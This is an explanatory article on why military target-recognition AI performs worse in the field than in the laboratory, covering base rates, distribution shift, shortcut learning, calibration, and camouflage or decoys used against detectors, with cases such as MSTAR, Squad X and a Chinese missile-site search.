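# Military AI in the laboratory and in the field: why performance differs, and how demonstration phases test the difference

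## What is measured in the laboratory, in a demonstration and in an operational test?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise targets, fly aircraft or advise a headquarters. Most recent systems use machine learning, in which developers collect many worked examples and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its answers match them. One common task is to find missile launchers in images taken from aircraft or satellites. This is an example of automatic target recognition, which means finding and classifying military objects in sensor data. Engineers first score such software on stored images. Later, officials may watch it at a demonstration, and soldiers may try it in conditions close to those of wartime before their service decides whether to use it.

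Results often get worse between the laboratory and the field. Laboratory performance is how well an algorithm scores on stored data or in simulation, under conditions its developers control. Field performance is how well the same algorithm works with real sensors, users, weather and opponents in the place of use. The gap is laboratory performance minus field performance. Both must be scored on the same measure, and the example of a real missile-site finder shows why this matters.

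### Training and scoring a missile-site finder

For *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to pick out launch sites in satellite images. The network is now old, but testers still count hits and misses in the same way. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. The team began with 94 image squares, or chips, about 250 metres on a side, each showing a known Chinese site. For every site they cut four more chips, 5 kilometres to the north, south, east and west, which gave them 376 examples of empty ground. They then rotated, mirrored and shifted the chips to produce almost 4.5 million training images.

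A network can come close to memorising the pictures it trained on, so its score on those pictures means little. Developers therefore split their collection into a training set, from which the algorithm learns, and a held-out test set, which they keep out of training and use only at the end. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the data for testing as a common practice. Most developers also keep a validation set, on which they compare versions of the algorithm while still building it. Marcum and colleagues had only 94 sites and could not spare many for testing, so they used cross-validation. They cut the collection into five parts, trained the network on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served once as the test set.

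The network produces a confidence figure for each chip, and the team counted an alarm only when that figure was 99 per cent or higher. Each chip falls into one of four groups: a site found, a site missed, a false alarm, or empty ground correctly passed over. These counts give three measures. Recall is the share of real sites that the network finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty chips that set off an alarm.

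The team then ran the network over about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China, an area with 16 sites, none of them in the training set. The network produced 9,278 alarms, which a second program merged into 2,079 candidate places.

| | Cross-validation | Search of south-eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Real sites | 94 | 16 |
| Sites found | 89 | 15 |
| Sites missed | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 6 | 2,064 |
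| Recall | 95% | 94% |
| Precision | 94% | 0.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.6% of empty chips | under 0.05% of all chips |

The cross-validation counts are calculated from published percentages and rounded to whole chips. The counts in the search column refer to places on the map, but the false-alarm rate in that column is the 9,278 alarms divided by the 19.7 million overlapping chips that the network processed.

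Recall was almost the same in the search as in cross-validation, though with 16 sites a single miss changes it by six points. Precision was 93 points lower in the search, even though the false-alarm rate was more than thirty times lower. That rate may have been higher in cross-validation because the 376 empty chips used there all came from the neighbourhood of a missile site and looked more like one than ordinary countryside does. Precision fell because sites were much rarer in the search. One chip in five showed a site in the laboratory collection, but almost none of the 19.7 million chips in the search did, so even a tiny error rate produced thousands of false alarms. At the laboratory rate of 1.6 per cent, there would have been about 315,000.

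The same rarity makes accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, a poor guide. The Department of Defense gives the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. Such a program is almost perfectly accurate but useless. Users cannot simply trust the confidence figure either. Calibration is the agreement between an algorithm's stated confidence and how often it is right, and here it was very poor. All the candidate places rested on alarms of at least 99 per cent confidence, but fewer than one in a hundred held a missile site.

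Developers can lower the detection threshold to find more sites, but this also produces more false alarms. Raising it reduces both. The right threshold depends on how the detections are used. An analyst who can dismiss a wrong candidate in about a second will tolerate thousands of them, but false alarms are much less acceptable when a weapon acts on each one.

### Why the test set resembles the training set

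Labelling images takes a lot of work. For *Anthropogenic Object Localization* (2023), a later study of the same kind of search, people spent almost 114 hours marking 1,826 aircraft, storage tanks and road overpasses around Beijing and Springfield, Missouri. Images of missile launchers are harder to collect, because launchers are scarcer and their owners move and conceal them. A developer who has gathered one good collection will therefore usually divide it between training and testing rather than gather a second. The Department of Defense tells testers to check that the parts are statistically similar.

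Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the Pentagon, explain why test data should be kept separate from training data. Users care about the error rate over everything the algorithm might encounter, which nobody can compute from a finite sample. The error rate on the training set is a biased estimate, because training works by reducing that error. A separate test set drawn from the same source gives an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm will perform on further data from that source. The test set must be large enough that chance in the sampling does not dominate the result, and varied enough to cover the targets, sensors and weather that matter.

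The estimate holds only for further data from that source. If the training images came from one satellite in summer, so did the test images, and a high score is evidence about performance on that satellite's summer images. It does not show how well the algorithm would perform on winter images or on images from a drone's camera. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) describes the same limit for training scores, which measure performance relative to the training collection and are valid for operations only if that collection represents the conditions of use. A difference between the data an algorithm was trained and tested on and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift.

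Marcum and colleagues had to set such a limit themselves. They left out about 5 per cent of the land in their study area, or 5,120 square kilometres, because the only images of it were too coarse for a network trained at one-metre resolution. That was reasonable for an experiment, and the excluded land contained no missile sites. Their 94 per cent recall therefore has an operating envelope, a stated set of conditions for which the claim is made. It applies to Chinese sites less than about 250 metres across, in images of about one-metre resolution. An analyst searching the excluded land would have had no measured score to rely on.

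A reliable estimate of error also requires that developers not use the test set to make decisions. Brown and colleagues warn that doing so makes the error look artificially low. They had seen many defence projects neglect this principle, where data are costly and it is tempting to train on all of them. By their standard, the 95 per cent in the table is a validation result, because Marcum's team used cross-validation scores to choose both the network and the alarm threshold. The search of south-eastern China was the cleaner test. Brown and colleagues propose dividing the work between three parties: a developer who builds the algorithm, an independent evaluator who keeps a test set the developer has never seen, and operators who monitor the algorithm's performance in service.

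### From the laboratory to the unit

An army that wants to buy the missile-site finder can put the software through several kinds of trial, whose names are easy to confuse. The definitions here are American because the United States has written most of them down.

A developmental test checks whether a system meets its technical specification. Government test centres run it together with the office that manages the purchase, and engineers or test staff normally operate the system. The pass marks come from the contract and the stated requirements, for example recall of at least 90 per cent on images from a named satellite. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a report by the Pentagon's outside advisers, equates developmental testing with verification, the check that a product meets its requirements. A system that passes moves on to operational testing, and one that fails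 goes back to its designers.

The Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*, a guide for Pentagon purchasing staff, defines a demonstration as an evaluation of whether a prototype can do what it was developed to do. The sponsor or the developer usually runs it, often with the developer's engineers operating the system. It has pass marks only if the sponsor sets them beforehand. It is followed by a funding decision to stop, continue development or start a purchase. A demonstration phase is a planned series of such trials in increasingly realistic conditions, held before a decision to buy or field the system. In the United States, prototypes that enter major programmes still have to go through formal developmental and operational tests.

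An experiment tests a hypothesis. Researchers or a service's experimental unit run it, and the operators may be soldiers or stand-ins. It has no pass mark, because a refuted hypothesis is also a result. The findings help decide what to develop or study next. Marcum and colleagues ran an experiment on their own software. Three students with several hundred hours of experience in image analysis searched the area by eye, which took them 60 hours on average. Four novices worked through the network's list of candidates instead and needed 42 minutes. Allowing for the land left out, that was 81 times faster, and the two groups were about equally accurate. However, one novice found only 11 of the 16 sites although 15 were on the list, a shortfall that scoring the algorithm alone would not have revealed.

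An exercise tests the troops. A commander runs it to train a unit, which uses whatever equipment it has. Any marks go to the unit, and the results inform decisions about its readiness or further training. The National Academies' *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) quotes the US military dictionary, which describes a field exercise as simulated war in which one side is actually present while the other may be imaginary or in outline. An imaginary enemy seriously limits what an exercise can show about target recognition, because there are no launchers hidden under nets to find. Armies have nonetheless tried to learn about both troops and equipment from one event. An article published by ALSA, a US military centre for doctrine shared between the services, describes how the Army in 2018 picked an exercise, Orient Shield 19, and an experiment, Cyber Blitz 19, for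 a pilot programme to combine the two.

An operational test measures whether users can carry out the mission with the system, and its pass marks are based on that mission. US law defines it as a field test "under realistic operational conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat when "typical military users" operate it. Each service has an independent organisation that runs these tests, and the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them separately from the programmes. For the missile-site finder, the test would measure whether a tired imagery team, working with whatever pictures it gets that night, can report launchers before they drive away. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), which deals with the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), a system that passes is cleared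 for use in the field, and one that fails returns to developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing in general, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

Testing the whole system can expose faults that a test of the algorithm cannot. In the Chinese search, the network did find the sixteenth site, with a confidence of 99.999 per cent. But the program that merged neighbouring alarms discarded the alarm because there were no others beside it, so no analyst saw the site.

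Engineers summarise progress on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. At level 4, components work in a laboratory. At level 5, components work in a "relevant environment", and at level 6 a prototype does. At level 7, a prototype works in an operational environment. The Defense Science Board notes that the relevant environment for level 6 can be a high-fidelity laboratory or a simulated operational environment.

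Software that learned from examples drifts in performance after fielding when the world changes, opponents adapt or a unit takes it to a new region. Developers then have to collect new data, retrain the algorithm and test it again. The National Academies committee thought it certain that fielded algorithms will meet conditions missing from their training data, and concluded that the old sequence of separate developmental and operational tests fails for AI. The Defense Science Board was less concerned about target recognition. It reasoned that tanks and sensors change slowly and that training data exist for many environments, so today's test processes are generally adequate for software that looks for major combat equipment.

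A laboratory score cannot settle which of them is right. That depends on what causes the gap between laboratory and field performance, and on whether a demonstration phase can reveal the gap before a force has bought the system and come to depend on it.

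## Why does an algorithm do worse in the field?

An algorithm's error rate is an average over the inputs it receives, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose that a vehicle detector errs on 2 per cent of images of open ground and 30 per cent of images of woodland. If 90 per cent of its developers' test images show open ground and the rest show woodland, its laboratory error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8 per cent. If a brigade then uses the detector in a region where 70 per cent of images show woodland and the rest show open ground, its error rate rises to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 30% = 21.6 per cent, even though the software and its error rate on each kind of ground are unchanged.

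The general formula replaces the two kinds of ground with every image that could turn up:

expected error = Σ P(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and f(x) is the algorithm's answer. The loss, L, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. P(x, y), the data distribution, is how often each pairing of image and label occurs, and the sum runs over all pairings. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this quantity the true risk. The average loss over a test set estimates the true risk only for the distribution the test images came from, and the brigade needs the error under a different one. Ten thousand more images from the old source would put the laboratory error at 4.8 per cent, give or take about 0.4 points, but would not reveal the 21.6 per cent error in the field.

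The distribution can change in several ways, and the remedies differ. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define three of them in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. In a covariate shift, the images change but the correct label for any given image stays the same, so P(x) changes while P(y|x) does not. In a label shift, the frequency of the labels changes, for instance because targets become rarer, but each type of target looks as it did before, so P(y) changes while P(x|y) does not. In a concept shift, the same image needs a new label, so P(y|x) changes. For example, an algorithm that learned to mark every T-72 tank as hostile will mislabel friendly tanks in a war where both armies use T-72s, however clear the image. A real deployment usually involves several of these shifts at once.

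### A different sensor, angle, season or place

Covariate shift makes real algorithms less accurate because training fits them to the images in the collection and does little to constrain their behaviour on other images. The correct answer for each image stays the same, so a perfect algorithm would be unaffected.

A change in viewing angle can make an algorithm much less accurate on radar images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, by day or night and through cloud, and the picture depends strongly on how steeply the radar points down. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained networks on ATRNet-STAR, which contains radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types at four downward angles, and tested them at angles missing from their training. Accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points for every 15 degrees between the test angle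 and the nearest training angle. This is plausibly because shadows change length and different parts of the vehicle return the strongest echoes, though Shaya did not test this. A reconnaissance aircraft that has to fly lower or stand further off than planned would have the same problem.

Season has a similar effect. An algorithm whose training data include no freezing weather will not be accurate in frost, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). The committee also lists slower changes, such as dirt building up on a sensor, and notes that updating the sensor's software can alter the data. Hodge and colleagues add faults in the vehicle or aircraft that carries the algorithm. For example, a camera may start to blur, a worn mounting may vibrate, or one program may report a temperature in Celsius to another that expects Fahrenheit. Such faults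 can cause errors even when the enemy and the landscape are as the developers expected. Testing a camera on a laboratory bench would miss the shaking caused by driving a tracked vehicle.

*SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared how object detectors perform on terrain in two countries. It tested 35 versions of detectors on pictures of inert copies of two small landmines. The training pictures showed grass and gravel in Italy. One set of test pictures also came from Italy, and the other came from the United States, with different vegetation, slopes, distances and camera positions. The detector that scored best on the Italian test pictures was not the best on the American ones, so a buyer who chose by the Italian score would not have got the best one for the American terrain.

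The same work shows why terrain should not be blamed too quickly, since much of the apparent failure to cope with new ground came from a labelling error. In the original release of the collection, the labels for the two mine types were numbered one way in Italy and the opposite way in the United States, so correct identifications counted as mistakes. After Lekhak and colleagues corrected the numbering, the average score of one family of detectors on the American pictures rose by about 25 points.

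### When targets are rare

Precision collapsed in the missile-site search because sites were so rare. Rarity can have this effect even when every image looks just like the training images. For example, a detector might have a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If its developers test it on 1,000 images, half of which contain a target, it finds 450 of the 500 targets and raises 25 false alarms on the 500 empty images. So 450 of its 475 alarms are correct, a precision of about 95 per cent.

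A reconnaissance unit then runs the detector on 100,000 images, of which 100 hold a target. The detector finds 90 of the targets and raises 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 empty images. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 1.8 per cent. The model, its recall and its false-alarm rate have not changed. Its accuracy has even risen, from 92.5 to 95.0 per cent, because nearly all the images are now empty.

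The general rule is easiest to see as a ratio:

correct alarms / false alarms = (recall / false-alarm rate) × (targets / empty images)

This detector's recall is 18 times its false-alarm rate, so it produces 18 correct alarms for each false one when there is one target for every empty image. When there are 999 empty images for every target, it produces 18 correct alarms for every 999 false ones, which means about one alarm in 56 is correct. To get back to 95 per cent precision without losing recall, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.005 per cent, or one empty image in 20,000.

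It is easier to raise precision by looking again. If a second sensor has the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, acting only when both raise an alarm increases precision to about 24 per cent. A third such sensor would increase it to 85 per cent but reduce recall to 73 per cent, because all three sensors must now detect the target. However, independence is hard to achieve, because a fallen tree that resembles a gun barrel in one picture will probably resemble one in the next.

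Developers need to know roughly how rare targets will be before they can set a sensible alarm threshold. Test collections are a poor guide to this. In the corrected landmine collection, 27 per cent of the Italian test pictures contain a mine, compared with 81 per cent of the American ones. The American pictures show harder terrain, but they are easier in another respect because there are fewer empty pictures on which to raise a false alarm. A robot driving along a real road will usually film long stretches with no mine.

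### Recognising the field instead of the tank

MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark for radar target recognition since the US military released it in the late 1990s. Good networks now identify about 99 per cent of its test images correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel-wide border of ground. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

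The general name for this is shortcut learning. Training strengthens any feature that separates the labels in the training images, including the grass in the background if it always appears with the same vehicle. Suppose engineers photograph a tank in one meadow on a dry day and a truck in another meadow after rain. Telling wet grass from dry may then be easier than telling the vehicles apart. Splitting the pictures into a training set and a held-out test set does not expose the shortcut, because the same meadows are in both.

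Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the vehicle, its radar shadow and the ground around it each contribute to a network's result on the MSTAR images. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that assigns credit to each part by averaging what it adds to every possible combination of the others. The ground received between 27 and 50 per cent of the credit in eight networks. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the plants affect the radar echo. For each vehicle type, the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle also followed a similar pattern in the training and test images. When the team randomised that relative brightness, the ground's share of the credit fell, though the larger networks still used the ground's texture.

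Relying on the background as a shortcut does no harm until the background changes. Shaya trained a network on ATRNet-STAR images from two plain scenes and tested it on images from a city, a factory and a wood. Cropping the test images to a square around the vehicle raised accuracy by 8 points, so the background had been causing some of the errors. Even then, accuracy was only 30.8 per cent, against 94.7 per cent for similarly cropped images from the training scenes. The ground outside the square therefore explains only a small part of the failure. Some of the rest may come from ground inside the square, which was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle fills a box of about 45 by 45 pixels.

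Shaya compared SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images, with one first trained on ordinary photographs. SARATR-X relied more on the background, despite its radar training. With the MSTAR vehicles blanked out, it was still right 79.2 per cent of the time, about six points more often than the other network. The two scored the same on complete images, so the usual test would not have shown the difference. Shaya used only one training recipe for each network, so another might have reduced the reliance on the background.

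A detector trained on staged data can also learn shortcuts. Lekhak and colleagues found that some boxes in the original landmine labels enclosed the markers or tags beside a mine as well as the mine. A detector that learns to find tags will do well at the test site but badly on a road where the enemy has laid mines without them.

Developers also use synthetic images, which are generated by computer, because enemy equipment is hard to photograph and a computer can render it from any side. However, a simulated scene contains only what its programmers thought to include. If they left out mud, wet leaves and half-open hatches, these will be missing from both the training and the test images, so the laboratory score will not fall. Major Christopher Clark, who leads AI work at the Marine Corps' data office, spoke about synthetic data at a conference covered in GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense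 Officials Highlight 'Problem-First' Approach to AI Development* (2026). He said that prototypes trained on clean, well-organised synthetic data often work badly on real data, which are messy and keep changing, but he gave no figures. At the same event, Guy Kiyokawa of the defence contractor Leidos defended synthetic data as an important step for early prototypes, but considered real operational data critical once a pilot project begins. For radar, Shaya notes that simulated and measured images still differ, so anyone who fills a gap with simulated images needs to check the effect separately.

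### Unknown vehicles and misplaced confidence

An ordinary network trained on MSTAR can assign only ten labels, including bulldozer and truck, so it will give an image of an ambulance one of those ten. Tamang and colleagues count new types of object as a semantic shift, a broader term for changes in the relation between images and labels. Their example is a program that has learned only cats and dogs and is shown a fox.

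Shaya tested something close to this. Thirty of the 40 civilian vehicle types had training images at downward angles of both 15 and 60 degrees, and the other ten had them at 15 degrees only. Tested at 60 degrees, the network recognised those ten types 9.0 per cent of the time. It had done better, at 22.4 per cent, when no type had training images at 60 degrees. It labelled 89.5 per cent of the images of the ten types as one of the other thirty, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing. The network had apparently learned to associate the look of a steep radar image with the thirty types it had seen that way in training. It recognised those thirty 69 per cent of the time, so a user who tried the system on them would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The network had still seen the ten types in training, whereas it would have no correct label to give a vehicle type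 it had never seen.

Shaya calls such errors confident but reports no confidence scores. There are still good reasons to expect high confidence in wrong answers. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and turn the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual method raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for bus become 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If a new camera with stronger contrast triples the scores to 6, 3 and 0, confidence in "tank" rises to 95 per cent, though the picture contains no better evidence of a tank. The percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores. An unfamiliar object can also produce a large gap, and the method reserves no percentage for "none of these".

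Calibration, too, is an average over the images it was measured on. If a detector is well calibrated in the laboratory, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives at 80 per cent confidence on laboratory images are correct. In the field, its accuracy can fall while its confidence stays the same, because the detector still calculates confidence in the same fixed way and receives no correct answers to adjust it by.

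If targets are rarer in the field than in the images used for calibration, that alone makes a detector's confidence scores too high. When half the calibration images contain a target, an alarm at 99 per cent confidence has odds of 99 to 1 of being right. If only one image in 1,000 contains a target in the field, those odds fall by a factor of 999, and the chance that the alarm is right is about 9 per cent. This partly explains why so few of the high-confidence candidates in the missile-site search by Marcum and colleagues were real. An analyst who knows how common targets are in the field can calculate the correction, as long as the targets and the empty ground look the same as they did in the calibration images.

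Later changes to a model can also worsen its calibration. The National Academies reproduce curves from OpenAI showing that GPT-4, a language model, stated probabilities that matched its accuracy less closely after the company added what the committee calls guardrails.

Engineers can add a monitor that warns when the data look unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues call it a filter if it is part of the model itself, which saves computing, and a wrapper if it is a second algorithm around the model, which gives a more independent check. In 2023 the National Academies committee wrote that AI models could not robustly detect unfamiliar data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares open-source monitors for drones and earth observation on whether they detect a shift in the data and how long they take. The delay matters on a small drone, where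 a second algorithm has to share the processor with the first.

### Processors, heat and operators

Even if the laboratory images matched the field perfectly, an algorithm could still do worse there because it may have to run on weaker hardware. Developers often train and score an algorithm on large computers with plenty of power and cooling, while a drone carries a small processor and a battery. To make the model run on the drone, engineers store its numbers with fewer digits, remove connections that seem to matter little, or shrink the images before processing them. Halving the height and width of an image leaves a quarter of its pixels, so a truck that was 20 pixels long is now 10 pixels long. Developers measured the laboratory score before these changes, so they need to test the modified version separately.

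Tests on stored images also don't show the effect of delay, because the target doesn't move while the algorithm processes the picture. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers almost 17 metres a second. If the drone needs half a second to process a picture, the truck is about 8 metres from the place where the algorithm locates it. Heat can lengthen the delay, since many processors slow down when they get hot. It also affects thermal cameras, which show differences in temperature, so a parked vehicle is hard to make out when the ground around it is equally warm. Jamming can cut the video link or the satellite navigation that the whole system depends on.

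Performance in the field also depends on how the operator responds to alarms, even when the algorithm stays the same. The detector described earlier has 90 per cent recall and, where one image in 1,000 holds a target, 1.8 per cent precision. An operator who accepts every alarm leaves both figures unchanged. One who grows tired of false alarms and ignores them all reduces recall to zero. A careful operator who confirms 80 per cent of the correct alarms and rejects 90 per cent of the false ones raises precision to about 13 per cent but lowers recall to 72 per cent. Practice on the developers' test images, where nearly 19 alarms in 20 are correct, may encourage operators to trust alarms too much in the field.

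The design of the interface matters too. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a programme called Squad X that gave infantry squads robots, drones and software to help them notice threats. According to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), users wanted an interface they could learn in an hour or less, with every action within two taps of the screen. Staff Sergeant Andrew Hall, who advised the programme for the Marine Corps, expected early feedback from Marines to prevent the final product from being unused or used improperly.

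### An opponent who responds

Unlike the weather, an opponent can respond to a detector by exploiting whatever it does badly. The vehicle detector at the start of this section had an error of 21.6 per cent on the assumption that seven images in ten showed woodland. If the enemy learns of the detector and parks every vehicle under trees, the error on images of those vehicles is 30 per cent, and it will rise further if the enemy finds a better hiding place. An average over past conditions is then too optimistic, and the error in the worst conditions the opponent can create in practice matters more.

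Many published attacks on AI assume free access to the model. The National Academies thought these attacks unlikely to be practical against the US Air Force's protected systems. Camouflage and decoys, however, need no such access. An opponent can also use them to influence training, by letting the other side photograph disguised vehicles and train a model on the pictures.

In autumn 2023, Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of bombers at the Engels air base after repeated drone attacks. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who gave tyres on wings as a classic example of something that makes it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft from above.

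In 2026, when Ukraine was using AI-assisted drones to attack supply routes far behind the front, Russian units painted black and white zebra stripes on trucks. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy expected the stripes to affect any detector whose training images did not include them. De Cubber also said that developers keep such detectors narrow so that one trained to recognise military buses does not also identify school buses as targets. That narrowness makes a detector more likely to miss a painted truck. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* reports doubts that the paint helps much, because it may barely show up on thermal cameras, developers can retrain detectors quickly, and people can see a striped truck more easily in open country. Neither outlet gives hit rates for painted and unpainted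 trucks. The paint shows that Russian units took the threat of machine vision seriously enough to act, but this is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

The best-known story of people outwitting a military detector comes from the Squad X programme. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts it from the memory of Phil Root, who had managed the programme. The system was meant to detect people approaching a squad in a city. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it so that the engineers could improve the algorithm. On the seventh day, Root turned the test into a game, in which any Marine who could touch the robot undetected would win. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*, which draws on a published excerpt, adds that the robot stood in the middle of a roundabout.

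Eight Marines tried to approach without the algorithm detecting them, and by Root's account all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and walked up behind its branches. The algorithm had learned from people who were walking, and the Marines looked different from those people. A human guard would still have recognised them easily, so this was a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same. The Marines had produced it deliberately within a day.

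Squad X itself is well documented. DARPA describes experiments with Marines at Twentynine Palms, California, in 2018 and early 2019, and names the companies involved, Lockheed Martin and CACI. Its release does not describe the game. The story therefore rests on Root's memory, and the press reports do not independently confirm it because they repeat the book. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* does not give the date of the game, a description of the algorithm, its alarm threshold or the methods of three of the eight Marines. The most serious omission is a baseline for how often the detector caught people without disguises. If it caught nearly everyone who simply walked up to it that day, the disguises defeated it, but if it missed half of them, some of the eight might have got through without any disguise. Scharre also told Task & Purpose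 that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone later. The anecdote is good evidence that soldiers will quickly think of things that engineers have not, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a detector will fail.

### What more data can repair

Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector built for cars in Europe to show where more data would help. The detector's operating envelope, meaning the conditions in which its makers claimed it would work, covers European signs but not Chinese ones. The detector may still miss a rare European sign because it had too few pictures to learn from, and more pictures of European roads would help. It may fail to learn a common sign despite plenty of pictures because of how the developers set up the training, and would then need better training. Recognizing Chinese signs would require a wider envelope, supported by new data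 and new tests.

As with the rare sign, a force can usually close much of the gap left by missing seasons, landscapes, sensors and viewing angles if it can get the right pictures. Shaya trained on 230 images per vehicle type and tested at a viewing angle of 45 degrees. Accuracy was 71.0 per cent when all the training images were taken at 30 degrees, but 63.9 per cent when they were divided between 15 and 30 degrees, because fewer of them came from the angle nearest to the test. A mix of angles might still improve accuracy with a much larger collection, which Shaya did not try.

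Correcting a shortcut also requires particular data. Another thousand pictures of the tank in the same meadow would only strengthen the algorithm's association between the two, while pictures of the same tank in a dozen places, and of other vehicles in that meadow, would weaken it. Real images can supply what synthetic ones have left out. More data can also partly solve the problem of rare targets, because pictures of empty but confusing ground can lower the false-alarm rate. But the targets are still rare, so that rate has to be very low.

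A force cannot train an algorithm on a vehicle that no one has photographed. Until someone does, the best it can do is recognise that an image is unlike the training data and hand the decision to a person. An unfamiliar viewing angle is easy to detect because a radar operator always knows the angle. Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst whenever the angle is far from the nearest training images of a candidate vehicle. There is no equally simple way to detect that the vehicle itself is new.

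More training images will not fix an overheating processor, a jammed link or an inattentive operator. Training also cannot teach an algorithm to distinguish two vehicles that look identical at ten pixels, because the image does not contain the necessary information. These problems call for better equipment, different tactics or more practice.

More training data helps only temporarily against an opponent who can adapt. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a detector would need retraining on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which the Russians could change the pattern. A truck with black and white swirls instead of stripes had already appeared.

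## How large is the gap, and can a better laboratory test predict it?

In late 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described an experimental missile-finding program that did well under perfect conditions and badly after a small change. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson put its accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent".

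Simpson said that the program was right about a quarter of the time but was confident that it was right 90 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent in the headline is therefore the program's confidence, not its laboratory accuracy, and the 65-point difference measures poor calibration. Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the original sensor, so the public cannot calculate the gap between laboratory and field. The gap would be 70 points if the program scored 95 per cent with that sensor, and 50 points if it scored 75 per cent.

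The 25 per cent figure is hard to interpret too. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which of them lowered the score. Simpson did not say how many images were used or whether missed missiles and false alarms both counted as errors. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but the original account mentions only data from another sensor, which engineers could have loaded at a desk.

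Few public military cases include both laboratory and field scores. In one that does, the missile-site search by Marcum and colleagues, recall was almost unchanged in the field but precision was 93 points lower. Armed forces have a good reason not to publish such pairs, since an opponent who knew the conditions in which a detector fails would know where to hide. Even for Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known image-analysis programme, only scattered accuracy figures are public. Radar-image researchers have measured the drop more exactly, because they share their data and anyone can repeat the test.

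### Near-perfect scores on one field

Researchers call the standard test for the MSTAR radar images of military vehicles the standard operating condition. Developers train on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees downwards, and test on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Little else differs between the two sets, which helps to explain the scores of about 99 per cent.

Extended operating conditions deliberately change the test images, which may show the vehicle from a steeper angle, partly hidden, or in a version with different side skirts. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 50 standard and extended set-ups for MSTAR and reports that many algorithms have reached peak scores on the popular ones, including changes of angle and vehicle version. However, most of the public MSTAR images show a vehicle in the middle of the picture at the same grassy location,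 so a test can change the vehicle without changing the background.

Radar engineers have known for two decades that clutter, the echoes from everything around a target, inflates MSTAR scores. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher, Rosenbach and Schiller showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods did well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images had in common. They warned against expecting the same results elsewhere. Neural networks have the same weakness. In 2018 Heiligers and Huizing found that a network with 97.6 per cent accuracy relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. When Belloni and colleagues blanked out the clutter in test images, another network's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent. Blanking out the vehicle instead reduced it to 27 per cent.

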